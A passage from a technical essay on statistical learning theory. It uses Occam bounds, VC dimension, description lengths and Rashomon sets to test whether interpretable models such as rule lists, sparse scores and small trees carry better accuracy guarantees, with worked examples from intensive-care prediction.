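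$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far from the best model it may end up. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants this guarantee has a reason to express what they already know as a simple class, as far as they can. He calls this a means-ends argument. It doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it avoids the problem of language, because VC dimension does not depend on how we describe the individual models.

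He also states its limits. The guarantee is relative to the class, and even the best model in the class may be poor. Taken to the extreme, the advice would be to choose a class with only one model, which leaves nothing to learn. We have to use our knowledge of the subject to decide how far to favour simplicity.

Sterkenburg's argument justifies committing in advance to a small set of candidate models, but it does not favour rule lists in particular, because it applies equally whether or not a person could read the models. To shatter $d$ patients, a class needs at least $2^d$ models, so the list of a million arbitrary networks has a VC dimension of at most 20 and is simple by his definition.

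### When the shortest program fits the noise

The guarantee for models with no training errors is so much tighter than the general one that a developer might decide to look for the shortest model that fits her records perfectly. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, worked out what this costs her when the outcomes are noisy. Their learner returns the shortest program, in a general-purpose language, that reproduces every training label. Suppose some rule $h^*$ predicts every outcome correctly except that chance flips each one with probability $q$. No model can have a risk below $q$. As the sample grows, the learner's risk approaches

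$$2q(1-q),$$

which for 10% noise is 18%.

The construction explains the extra errors. Among 10,000 patients, about 1,000 have outcomes that disagree with $h^*$. One program that fits the data perfectly is $h^*$ plus a list of those 1,000 patients as exceptions. New patients will hardly ever match an exception, so the program's risk stays near 10%. But the program has to store enough about each exception to recognise it, which takes 100,000 bits at 100 bits per patient.

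A much shorter program combines $h^*$ with a pseudo-random function that flips about 10% of all its answers, using a seed chosen so that the flips fall on exactly those patients in the sample whose labels differ from $h^*$. Such a seed takes about $nH(q)$ bits, where $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, or about 4,690 bits here. On new patients, the function still flips 10% of the answers at random. The program is wrong when either it or chance flips an answer, but not both, which happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The shorter program therefore predicts worse than the longer one, although both have a training error of zero.

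The noise could also vary between patients, making some outcomes harder to predict than others. Manoj and Srebro show that the limiting risk is then at most $1 - 2^{-H(q)}$, or about 28% when the best possible risk is 10%. The learner therefore never does as badly as guessing. The learner is idealised, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general and their construction searches every possible function. They also assume that patients with identical measurements have identical outcomes, because otherwise a perfect fit would be impossible. The 18% figure is therefore not a forecast for any practical tree-growing method.

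No theorem can guarantee a small gap between training error and risk for a model that fits noisy data perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if the best possible model has a risk of 10%, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least ten percentage points, however many patients there are.

The remedy is to accept some training errors in exchange for a shorter description. Suppose $h^*$ has a 100-bit description. Its training error is about 10%, or about 1,000 errors on 10,000 patients, and its penalty is 6.0 points, so its risk is at most about 16%. The perfect fit needs about 4,800 bits even before overheads, and the zero-error form of the bound guarantees only that its risk is at most about 33%. A developer who compared the two bounds would therefore choose $h^*$. Structural risk minimisation applies the same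 reasoning generally, choosing the model with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. Unlike the shortest perfect fit, the model chosen this way approaches the best possible risk as the data grow, provided the best predictor has a finite description.

In a sequel to his earlier paper, with the subtitle *Regularization*, Sterkenburg defends this rule as a norm: "Trade fit for simplicity." The developer arranges her models in a sequence of classes and gives each class a weight $w$, with the weights adding up to at most one. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for a model is

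$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \ln(1/w) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where VC and $w$ belong to the class that contains it. If every class holds a single model, the VC dimension is zero and we are back at the Occam bound, with $w = 2^{-L(h)}$. In that case the whole difference in penalty between one model and another comes from weights that the developer picked herself.

Her choice can lead to a less accurate model. For example, a three-bit rule might have an error rate of 20% and a 1,000-bit model one of 12%, both in training and on new patients. With 10,000 patients the bounds are 21.6% and 30.7%, so structural risk minimisation selects the worse model, and it continues to do so until there are about 45,500 patients. If the code had given the short codeword to the better model instead, the method would have selected that model with far fewer patients.

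### Whether networks lean towards simple functions

So far a network has had a short name only because somebody put it on a list, but there is some evidence that networks favour simple functions without such help. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely, and there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity by how far its string could be compressed, using a Lempel–Ziv method.

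Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a learner that picked functions uniformly at random would almost never produce a simple one. The network often did, because its probability of producing a particular function fell roughly exponentially with that function's complexity. This cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so the network was about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

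Mingard and colleagues varied this bias to test whether it was what made the network predict well. With one type of node, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias without changing the architecture. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made any errors, then tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the function to be learned was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that chose uniformly among the about $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fitting the training inputs did no better than chance.

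In another version of the experiment, the learners had to discard any function above a set complexity. The error of the uniform learner grew linearly as this ceiling rose, consistent with the zero-error bound. The error of the strongly biased network hardly changed once the ceiling was high enough to admit the right function, because the network seldom chose the more complicated functions available to it.

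The probabilities with which random weights produce each function are fixed before training, so they can serve as the prior in the Occam bound. A function that random weights produce once in a million draws has, in effect, a description length of about 20 bits, no matter how many weights the network has. Nobody can measure such small probabilities by sampling a large network, and the numerical bounds researchers have obtained for trained networks rely on other methods, such as compression.

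The evidence is limited because it comes from a very small problem, with seven yes-or-no inputs, and uses Lempel–Ziv compression as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. However, other measures of complexity gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues stress that the bias helps only when the data have simple structure. Averaged over every possible target function, all three of their learners would do equally badly.

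Sterkenburg and colleagues pursue this last point in a preliminary paper from August 2026, which brings together a critic and a defender of the learning-theory argument. They start from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which standard image networks fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Networks that can do this don't belong to a simple class, so the classical theorems cannot explain why they predict well on real labels. A popular explanation is that training picks out the simplest function that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class, and that they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. In their view, calling this preference for simplicity "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

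The Occam bound seems to be such a theorem, since every model has its own description length. They discuss bounds of this family in a footnote, where they say that such a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the problem. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to explain why networks work. An assessor is in an easier position, because she already has the model, its description under the agreed code and its training error. Her bound holds whether or not the world is simple. The assumption that models that fit the data are compressible matters earlier, when a developer is deciding whether to search among models with short descriptions.

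Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to support the assumption and endorse none of them. One could posit that nature is simple, which they think explains little. One could say that the way people collect and label data leaves simple patterns in it. Or one could argue the matter field by field. One can make a case for images, since photographs have statistical regularities that networks seem well suited to exploit. The case is weaker for tabular data, the form that intensive care records usually take. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a finding by Teney and colleagues that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is close to optimal for classifying images but a poor match for tabular data.

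## Bounds for sparse linear models, rule lists and trees

The second premise in the argument for simple models is that sparse and rule-based models have short descriptions. A developer can always make this false by choosing a contrived code, so it is fairer to test the premise under ordinary codes that anyone might choose before seeing a patient record.

### Counting the bits of a linear model

Take a linear model that can draw on $d$ features but gives a nonzero weight to only $k$ of them. An obvious code states $k$, then which $k$ features the model uses, then their weights at $b$ bits each:

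$$L = \log_2 d + \log_2\binom{d}{k} + kb,$$

where $\binom{d}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features from $d$. (The cut-off can be one of the weights, attached to a feature that always equals 1.) With 1,000 features, ten nonzero weights and 8 bits per weight, the three parts take 10, 78 and 80 bits, or 168 in total. A dense model, which uses all 1,000 features, needs 8,000 bits. The table gives the resulting limits on the generalisation gap for $\delta = 0.05$.

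| Nonzero weights, out of 1,000 | Description length | Largest gap, 10,000 patients | Largest gap, 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93 bits | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 168 bits | 7.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 692 bits | 15.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 1,274 bits | 21.1 points | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 8,000 bits | 53 points | 17 points |

The number of available features affects the limit much less than the number the model uses. If the developer could choose her ten features from a million instead of a thousand, the limit for 10,000 patients would rise only from 7.7 points to 9.9. Storing the ten weights at 32 bits each has a somewhat larger effect, raising the limit from 7.7 points to 12.0.

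The premise therefore holds for linear models by a wide margin, but a gap of 7.7 points between the training error and the bound is still large. A ten-weight model with a training error of 12% on 10,000 patients has a guaranteed risk of at most 19.7%, while predicting survival for every patient in the Swedish data would be wrong only 18.5% of the time. The sharper kl form of the inequality lowers the guarantee to 17.6%, which is barely better than that baseline.

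### Rule lists and trees

Suppose the developer fixes 1,000 yes-or-no conditions in advance and builds a list of five rules from them. The order of the rules matters, so naming the conditions takes $\log_2(1000 \cdot 999 \cdot 998 \cdot 997 \cdot 996)$, or about 50 bits. Each rule's prediction and the default prediction at the end take one bit each, for a total of about 56 bits. The gap is then at most 4.6 percentage points with 10,000 patients, or 1.4 with 100,000.

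For a decision tree, start at the top and write 1 for each question and 0 for each leaf, finishing one branch before beginning the next. A tree with $\ell$ leaves has $\ell - 1$ questions, so its shape takes $2\ell - 1$ bits. After each 1 comes the name of the question, and after each 0 the leaf's prediction. With $d$ possible questions, the total is

$$L = (2\ell - 1) + (\ell - 1)\log_2 d + \ell.$$

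The code doesn't have to include $\ell$ separately, because the sequence determines where the tree ends. A tree with eight leaves and 1,000 possible questions takes 93 bits, the same as a linear model with five weights.

Rule-based models have short descriptions only if they have few rules or leaves. A tree with 4,096 leaves takes about 53,000 bits to describe, even if it is only twelve questions deep. The penalty stays above 100 percentage points until there are about 18,400 patients, and it is still 13.6 points with a million.

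Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, reach a similar conclusion through VC dimension, the size of the largest set that a class can shatter. For lists of at most $k$ rules with one condition each, drawn from $d$ features, they prove that

$$k\log_2\frac{d+k}{k} \;\le\; \mathrm{VC} \;\le\; k\log_2(2d) + 2,$$

with both limits rounded down. Five rules and 1,000 features give a VC dimension between 38 and 56. The upper limit is close to the 56-bit code length because its proof also counts lists. It leaves out any list whose last rule makes the same prediction as the default, since deleting that rule changes nothing.

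Rudin, Letham and Madigan (2013) studied rule lists of unlimited length in *Learning Theory Analysis for Association Rules and Sequential Event Prediction*. According to Pellegrina and Vandin, they found that the VC dimension of such lists equals the number of available rules, which would be 1,000 here. The reduction from 1,000 to at most 56 comes entirely from limiting the list to five rules.

Pellegrina and Vandin use their bound to speed up training. Their algorithm, SamRuLe, finds the best rule list for a random sample of a very large data set, and they use the bound to calculate how large the sample must be. They define loss as the error rate plus a small penalty per rule. For five-rule lists on SUSY, a benchmark with five million records and 179 yes-or-no features, a sample of about 19,000 records is enough. If the best list's loss is at most 5%, the chosen list's loss is then within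 2.5 percentage points of it, with 95% confidence. In their experiments, the gap was much smaller than the guarantee allows.

The assumption of independent draws holds here because a computer makes the draws. But the guarantee covers only the five million records, and doesn't establish that they resemble future cases.

### Weights that nobody has rounded

The code for linear models assumes that each weight takes a fixed number of bits. Statistical theory usually treats weights as real numbers, and VC dimension covers that case. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, show that for linear classifiers with at most $k$ nonzero weights among $d$,

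$$k\log_2\frac{2d}{k} \;\le\; \mathrm{VC} \;\le\; 2k\log_2\frac{ed}{k}.$$

For ten weights out of 1,000, this puts the VC dimension between 77 and 161, compared with 1,000 for dense models.

*Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024), a paper on pruned neural networks, proves a looser upper limit by an argument that shows where the logarithm comes from. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the features. Once the choice is made, linear models on $k$ features can produce at most $(em/k)^k$ different labellings of $m$ patients. A class that shatters the $m$ patients must produce all $2^m$ labellings, so

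$$2^m \le \binom{d}{k}\left(\frac{em}{k}\right)^k.$$

Taking logarithms shows that $m$ is at most of order $k\log(d/k)$. As in the code, part of this bound comes from choosing the features and the rest from the weights.

The explicit guarantees that come from VC dimension are much looser, though. One standard form limits the gap to

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(\mathrm{VC}\,\ln\frac{2en}{\mathrm{VC}} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)},$$

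which for a VC dimension of 161 and 10,000 patients comes to 87 percentage points. Counting bits gives 12.0 points for the same ten weights at 32 bits each, which is how a computer would often store them anyway. For an assessor who wants a number, the code is far more useful than the VC dimension.

### Counting weights or adding them up

Finding the best ten features out of 1,000 means comparing about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets in the worst case. Most software avoids this search by using the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights (the L1 norm) instead of the number of nonzero weights (often called the L0 norm). The L1 penalty on a weight grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so fitting tends to set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, and the resulting model is often sparse.

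A limit on the L1 norm does not limit the number of nonzero weights, since ten weights of 1 and a thousand weights of 0.01 both add up to 10. Dividing every weight and the cut-off by 100 leaves every yes-or-no prediction unchanged and cuts the L1 norm to a hundredth. We can therefore rescale any linear classifier to meet any positive limit on the L1 norm, so such a limit does not reduce the VC dimension. Generalisation bounds based on the L1 norm use losses that depend on the size of the score as well as its sign, so rescaling changes the loss.

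A developer can still use the lasso and get the guarantee in the table, because the Occam bound covers every model in the code. She has to round the weights to 8 bits, count the nonzero weights, and recompute the training error of the rounded model.

Using L1 penalties or rounding may make a model less accurate. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding can change a model's error rate considerably, and that L1 penalties are guaranteed to find the right features only under conditions that seldom hold in practice. Abramovich and Grinshtein compare methods by their excess risk, the amount by which a model's risk exceeds the lowest possible. Their own method penalises the number of features and has to search all the subsets. It achieves an excess risk of order $\sqrt{k\ln(ed/k)/n}$, which no method can improve on in the worst case except by a constant factor. They note that the lasso falls short of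 this rate even under extra conditions on the data, and that Slope, a variant that penalises larger weights at a higher rate, attains it under such conditions.

### The bounds for integer scoring systems

Ustun and Rudin avoid rounding by searching directly for small whole-number weights. Their method, SLIM, minimises the training error plus a penalty $C_0$ for each feature used, so removing a feature lowers the objective only if the training error rises by less than $C_0$.

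Their basic bound is the Occam bound with equal shares for every allowed set of weights. With 49 features and a constant term, each given an integer weight from −10 to 10, there are $21^{50}$ possible scores, or 220 bits, and the gap for 10,000 patients is at most 8.8 points. Allowing exactly ten features reduces this to the 80 bits counted earlier and lowers the limit on the gap to 5.4 points.

A second theorem limits the number of features using only the per-feature penalty $C_0$. A score with no features has an objective value of at most 1 (an error rate of 100% and no penalties), so the best score can't have more than $1/C_0$ features. In practice this limit is weak. With $C_0 = 0.01$ it allows 100 features, which is no restriction when only 49 exist. To guarantee at most ten, $C_0$ has to be above 1/11, and SLIM would then drop any feature that improved training accuracy by less than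 nine percentage points. Limiting the number of features directly is simpler, and SLIM also permits this.

A third theorem uses the fact that the weights (2, 2) and (1, 1) give the same classifier, so only one of them needs a share of $\delta$. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) describes the improvement as usually small, but possibly large when there are many features and the weights are very small. The claim of a possibly large improvement looks like a counting error. The theorem counts vectors of fractions between 0 and 1, and there is only one such vector if every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. But $P$ features then allow $3^P - 1$ nonzero sets of weights, none of which is a positive multiple of another. A direct count gives almost no saving. For example, among scores with ten nonzero weights between −10 and 10, only about one in a thousand has weights that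 are all even.

More useful to an assessor is their result on how large the whole numbers need to be. Suppose that a linear model with real weights on $P$ features leaves every training patient at least a distance $\gamma$ from its boundary, and that no patient's vector of measurements is longer than $X$. Then some whole-number model with weights between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ does at least as well in training, provided that

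$$\Lambda > \frac{X\sqrt{P}}{2\gamma}.$$

With 49 yes-or-no features, $X$ is at most 7. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, $\Lambda = 246$ is enough, which takes about 9 bits per weight. In a large sample some patients will lie very close to the boundary, but a corollary lets the developer ignore a few of them, each of which adds at most one training error.

### When a demand for interpretability helps

Dziugaite and colleagues ask how the risk of a developer's model changes if an authority accepts only interpretable models. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that someone can judge whether each model is interpretable, and that this judgement does not depend on the training data. The learner picks the model with the lowest training error, either from the full class $H$ or from the interpretable subset $H_I$.

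The risk of the chosen model has two parts. Approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class. Estimation error is how much higher the chosen model's risk is, because the learner saw only a sample. Restricting the class from $H$ to $H_I$ can't reduce the approximation error, since the best model in $H$ is at least as good as the best in $H_I$.

The possible benefit is in the estimation error. Let $g$ be the largest difference, in either direction, between risk and training error for any model in the class. If $\hat h$ is the chosen model and $h^*$ the best one,

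$$R(\hat h) \le \hat R(\hat h) + g \le \hat R(h^*) + g \le R(h^*) + 2g,$$

so the estimation error is at most $2g$, and $g$ can't be larger for $H_I$ than for $H$.

Whether the restriction helps therefore depends on how much data there is. With far more examples than the VC dimension of $H$, the estimation error is small for both classes, so the restriction has almost no benefit to offset any increase in approximation error. With less data, it may reduce the estimation error by more than it increases the approximation error, but it may not, because a large class can have as little estimation error as a small one on the actual distribution of patients.

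The same trade-off appears in the guarantees. If the ten-weight model has a training error of 12% and the dense model 9%, the ten-weight model has the better guarantee with fewer than about 2.2 million patients.

Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if the full class contains a nearly perfect model and the interpretable subset doesn't, the larger class can have the smaller estimation error, because estimation error shrinks much faster with more data when mistakes are rare. Suppose that with 100,000 patients the dense model makes no training errors and the ten-weight model makes 5%. The general Occam bound on the true error rate is 16.7% for the dense model and 7.4% for the sparse one. The versions that account for low error rates give 5.5% and 6.3%, so the dense model has the better guarantee even though its description is nearly fifty times as long.

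Requiring interpretability can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues return to formulas with three clauses over $n$ yes-or-no variables. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no fast algorithm can always find such a formula, even when one fits the data perfectly. The search becomes easy if the learner may instead return a conjunction over the $(2n)^3$ derived variables. But with 100 variables, the readable formula takes about 475 bits to describe, while the conjunction takes eight million, at one bit per derived variable. For a perfect fit to 10,000 examples, the readable formula has a risk bound of 3.3%, while the conjunction's description is too long to give any guarantee.

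*Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) contains a milder version of this. Its model is a short rule list that decides some cases and passes the rest to an opaque model. If some list of $k$ rules covers a share $c$ of the training cases and is wrong on a share $b$ of those, the algorithm finds a list of at most $4k$ rules that covers at least $c/2$ of the training cases and is wrong on a share of at most $4b$ of those it covers. However, each rule in the new list may combine up to $k$ conditions. With $k = 3$ and 1,000 basic conditions, the original list takes about 33 bits to describe, while the new one may take about 400. At that length, the penalty for 10,000 patients rises from 3.6 percentage points to about 12.

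Those figures cover the combined system only if the opaque model was trained on separate data and can therefore be treated as fixed in the code. Otherwise, the description length must also include the opaque model.

### How developers lose the guarantee

All these numbers assume that the developer fixed the features, conditions and cut-offs before seeing the records. Many methods for building rule lists instead begin by mining the records for promising conditions. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) builds its lists from a preselected collection of conditions, excluding those that apply to few records. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which describes the CORELS algorithm, also requires each condition to cover a minimum number of records.

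Such filters are a sensible way to shorten the search, and the bound remains valid if it counts everything that could have passed through them. Counting only the conditions they keep is a mistake. Suppose the developer starts from 200 yes-or-no features and lets the software consider every combination of up to three, which gives 1,333,500 conditions. If mining keeps 1,000 and she chooses five, she might claim 56 bits and a gap of at most 4.6 points, but the correct figures are 108 bits and 6.2 points.

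Screening features by their correlation with the outcome does more damage. With 100 patients and 20,000 yes-or-no genetic markers unrelated to the disease, the best marker will typically disagree with the outcome in only about 30 patients by luck. If the developer reports it as though it had been her only candidate, the penalty is 12 points and the bound is 42%, although the true risk is 50%. Counting all 20,000 markers raises the penalty to 25 points and the bound to 55%, which holds and correctly gives no evidence that the marker predicts the disease.

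The choice of thresholds for continuous measurements is easy to overlook. Pellegrina and Vandin turn each measurement into yes-or-no features by placing four thresholds at evenly spaced quantiles of the data. This is harmless for their purpose, because they fix the thresholds before drawing the sample and make claims only about the full data set. But if a hospital computes quantiles from its training records and then makes claims about future patients, the yes-or-no conditions it uses depend on the sample.

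The repair increases the penalty only slightly. If the code allows 256 cut-offs on a fixed grid for each of 100 measurements, in either direction, there are 51,200 possible conditions. A five-rule list then takes 84 bits, and the penalty for 10,000 patients rises from 4.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

Langford describes the microchoice bound, a systematic way to count the bits needed to describe a model. The description is the list of choices, such as "second option" or "third option", that the learning algorithm made in response to the data. A choice among 16 options takes 4 bits. The options at each step may depend on earlier choices but not otherwise on the data. Langford applied the bound to decision trees on a collection of standard data sets, and it was never vacuous.

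A developer's choices are harder to audit than an algorithm's. She may drop some patients, redefine the outcome, merge two diagnoses or try another method after seeing a disappointing result. If she wrote down twenty such yes-or-no decisions beforehand, allowing for all of them adds 20 bits and raises the penalty for the five-rule list from 4.6 points to 5.3. The calculation fails when a decision has no list of alternatives, as when she looks at a plot and thinks of a new feature. Nobody can say how many other features she might have thought of had the plot looked different, so the number of bits to add is unknown.

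Judging whether a model is interpretable can cause the same problem. If a panel of doctors rejects the first model as unreadable and the developer picks another from the original code, the bound still holds because it already covered both models. The bound no longer holds if she then shrinks the code to the kinds of model the panel liked and claims a smaller penalty. Dziugaite and colleagues allow the judgement to be based on separate data, so she could show the panel models trained on one set of records, let the panel decide what counts as readable, and compute the bound from another set.

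## Whether interpretable models give up accuracy

A model with a shorter description can have a looser bound if its training error is much higher, as in the example of the invented score and network. Suppose a developer has 100,000 training records and 1,000 yes-or-no conditions that she fixed in advance. A five-rule list takes 56 bits to describe and has a penalty of 1.4 percentage points. She also trains an ensemble of twenty eight-leaf trees that predicts by weighted vote, which few people could follow. At 93 bits per tree and 7 bits per vote weight, the ensemble takes about 2,000 bits and has a penalty of 8.3 points. If the list is wrong on 25% of the training records and the ensemble on 15%, the ensemble has the better guarantee, with a bound of 23.3% compared with 26.4% for the list.

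The list wins only if its training error is within 6.9 points of the ensemble's, or within 2.2 points with a million records. The fourth premise, that simple models are available without losing too much accuracy, therefore depends on how many points a developer loses by insisting on a small model.

### Rudin's case

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. She writes that once such data has been preprocessed, there is often no significant difference in performance between simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and rule lists, and complex ones. The complex ones include neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and boosted trees (which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors).

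Rudin's best-known example compares the three-rule Florida list with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use and that has more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, as Rudin notes, so matching it does not show that the list would match a well-trained network.

Two other examples compare machine-learning models with each other. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The most accurate models the team eventually found were sparse, partly because reading earlier models helped the team correct the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable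 models did just as well as black boxes, and one won a prize.

She also thinks that published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of complex methods, because reviewers reject papers with small gains and researchers tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The same incentives could affect researchers who promote interpretable methods.

The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, argued in 2001 that accuracy generally requires complex methods, and called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART, his own 1984 algorithm, which uses rules of thumb to choose its splits and never optimises the tree as a whole. Modern algorithms can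 find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes.

Rudin suspects that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. In a linear model, predicted risk has to rise or fall with age at a constant rate. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each variable, so the predicted risk of rearrest can fall with age and then level off, though the curves make the model's description longer. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, told Breiman that an interpretable score had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on test data. Rudin considers this result typical, though Breiman thought it was an exception.

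### Rashomon sets

Breiman also described the phenomenon that Rudin uses against him. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models $F$, a tolerance $\theta$ and the model $\hat f$ with the lowest training error, the Rashomon set is

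$$S_\theta = \{\,f \in F : \hat R(f) \le \hat R(\hat f) + \theta\,\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of $F$ that belongs to the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model.

Having many near-best models does not guarantee that any of them is interpretable, since even a trillion could all be unreadable networks. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) therefore ask when a large Rashomon set (the set of near-best models) in a complex class $F_2$ implies that a simpler class $F_1$ inside it contains a good model.

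Their easiest case assumes that the simple class $F_1$ is a random sample of the complex class $F_2$. If a share $r$ of the models in $F_2$ is near-best, $N$ random draws all miss that share with probability at most $(1-r)^N$. With 100,000 simple models, a share of 0.0053% is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. They call this case artificial, because nobody chooses a class of rule lists by drawing at random from a larger class.

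A second theorem replaces the random draw with two assumptions. One is that the loss is smooth: if the outputs of two models are within a distance $\delta$ of each other, their losses differ by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. The other is that every model in the Rashomon set of $F_2$ has a neighbour in $F_1$ within $\delta$. Now take as many models from the Rashomon set as possible that are all more than $2\delta$ apart. No simple model can be within $\delta$ of two of them, so each has a different simple neighbour. The theorem concludes that the Rashomon set contains at least that many simple models, and the usual generalisation bounds for the small class $F_1$ apply to them. (Smoothness by itself puts their training loss within $\theta + K\delta$ of the best. They are sure to be in the set only if it also contains the area around each of the chosen models.)

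The second assumption is very strong. It also applies to the best model in $F_2$, so some simple model must have a training loss within $K\delta$ of the best, even if the Rashomon set is small. A larger set means there are more such simple models, which helps a developer who also needs one that doctors will accept. But an assessor can't infer from a large set alone that it contains a simple model. She also needs a reason to think that simple models can approximate the complex ones. The smoothness assumption suits losses based on scores or probabilities better than the error rate, because a tiny change in a score can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

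If a good simple model exists, the developer doesn't need to know which one it is. Suppose the best opaque model has a risk of 12% and some five-rule list has a risk of 13%. With 95% confidence, that list's training error on 10,000 records is at most 14.2%. The list with the lowest training error can't have a higher one, so its Occam bound is at most 18.8%.

### How large the measured sets are

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 public data sets, most of which had 15 to 25 features. They compared logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines with curved decision boundaries. They could not measure the Rashomon set of all these models together, so they estimated it using decision trees of depth seven. On every data set with a large estimated Rashomon ratio, the five methods' training accuracies were within about five points of each other, and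 each method's test accuracy was similarly close to its training accuracy.

The ratios they call large are around $10^{-37}$ percent because their class includes every way of labelling a tree's leaves. A tree seven questions deep has 128 leaves, and only one of the $2^{128}$ ways to label them gives every leaf its best label. This fraction is $2.94 \times 10^{-37}$ percent, exactly the ratio they report for a credit card data set. They sampled trees whose leaves already had the best labels, so practically every sampled tree appears to have qualified, whatever questions it contained. At that ratio, the random-draw theorem would need a simple class of about $2 \times 10^{39}$ models. Naming one of them would take 130 bits, which means a penalty of 6.8 points with 10,000 records.

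The tolerance of five percentage points was generous. If the best model for the Swedish intensive care patients had an error rate of 14%, a rule that predicts survival for everybody, with an error rate of 18.5%, would be in the Rashomon set. A large set may therefore mean that there are many good simple models, or that no model has learned much beyond the base rate. Five points is also too coarse for tasks with few errors. A model with a 5% error rate would count as nearly as good as one with a 1% error rate, even though it makes five times as many mistakes.

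### What noise does to the difference

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that simple models may do well on so many real data sets because the outcomes are partly random. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy.

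The simplest kind of noise is the one in Manoj and Srebro's example, where chance flips each outcome with the same probability $\rho$, below one half. As there, a model is wrong if it was wrong before or the outcome flipped, but not both, so an error rate of $e$ becomes

$$\rho(1-e) + (1-\rho)e = \rho + (1-2\rho)e.$$

With 25% noise, a 4% error rate becomes 27% and a 10% error rate becomes 30%. The better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from six percentage points to three.

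An assessor should care where the noise comes from. If clerks recorded the wrong outcome for a quarter of the patients, the better model's real lead is still six points, although the measured lead is only three. If the noise is chance in the outcomes themselves, the real lead is three points.

Noise also makes it harder to choose a complex model from a limited sample. If a model's error rate is $e$, its 0–1 loss on a single case has variance $e(1-e)$. When the error rate rises from 4% to 27%, the standard deviation of the loss more than doubles, and so does the main term in a bound that Semenova and colleagues prove for the gap between training and test accuracy. An analyst who checks her models on separate records will see complex ones do badly and switch to a simpler class. On four real data sets, adding label noise widened the gap for CART trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation (repeatedly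 training on part of the data and testing on the rest) then selected shallower trees.

A simpler class of models contains a larger share of near-best models than a more complex one. Semenova and colleagues confirmed this on 19 data sets, using trees of one to seven levels and linear models with one to four features. In a separate experiment on 12 data sets, flipping up to a quarter of the labels increased the average number of near-best trees. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets (the sets of near-best models) rests mostly on experiments.

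According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), an analyst with noisy labels has to simplify to avoid fitting the noise, even if a complex process generated the data. This reason weakens as the data grow. With enough records, she can estimate a complex model accurately despite the noise. Any accuracy advantage it has over a simpler model will then be visible on the noisy labels, multiplied by $1-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability that a label is flipped.

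Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculate how much simpler the best model becomes. Suppose a developer minimises the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. With noisy labels, she minimises

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)e + \lambda \times \text{leaves}.$$

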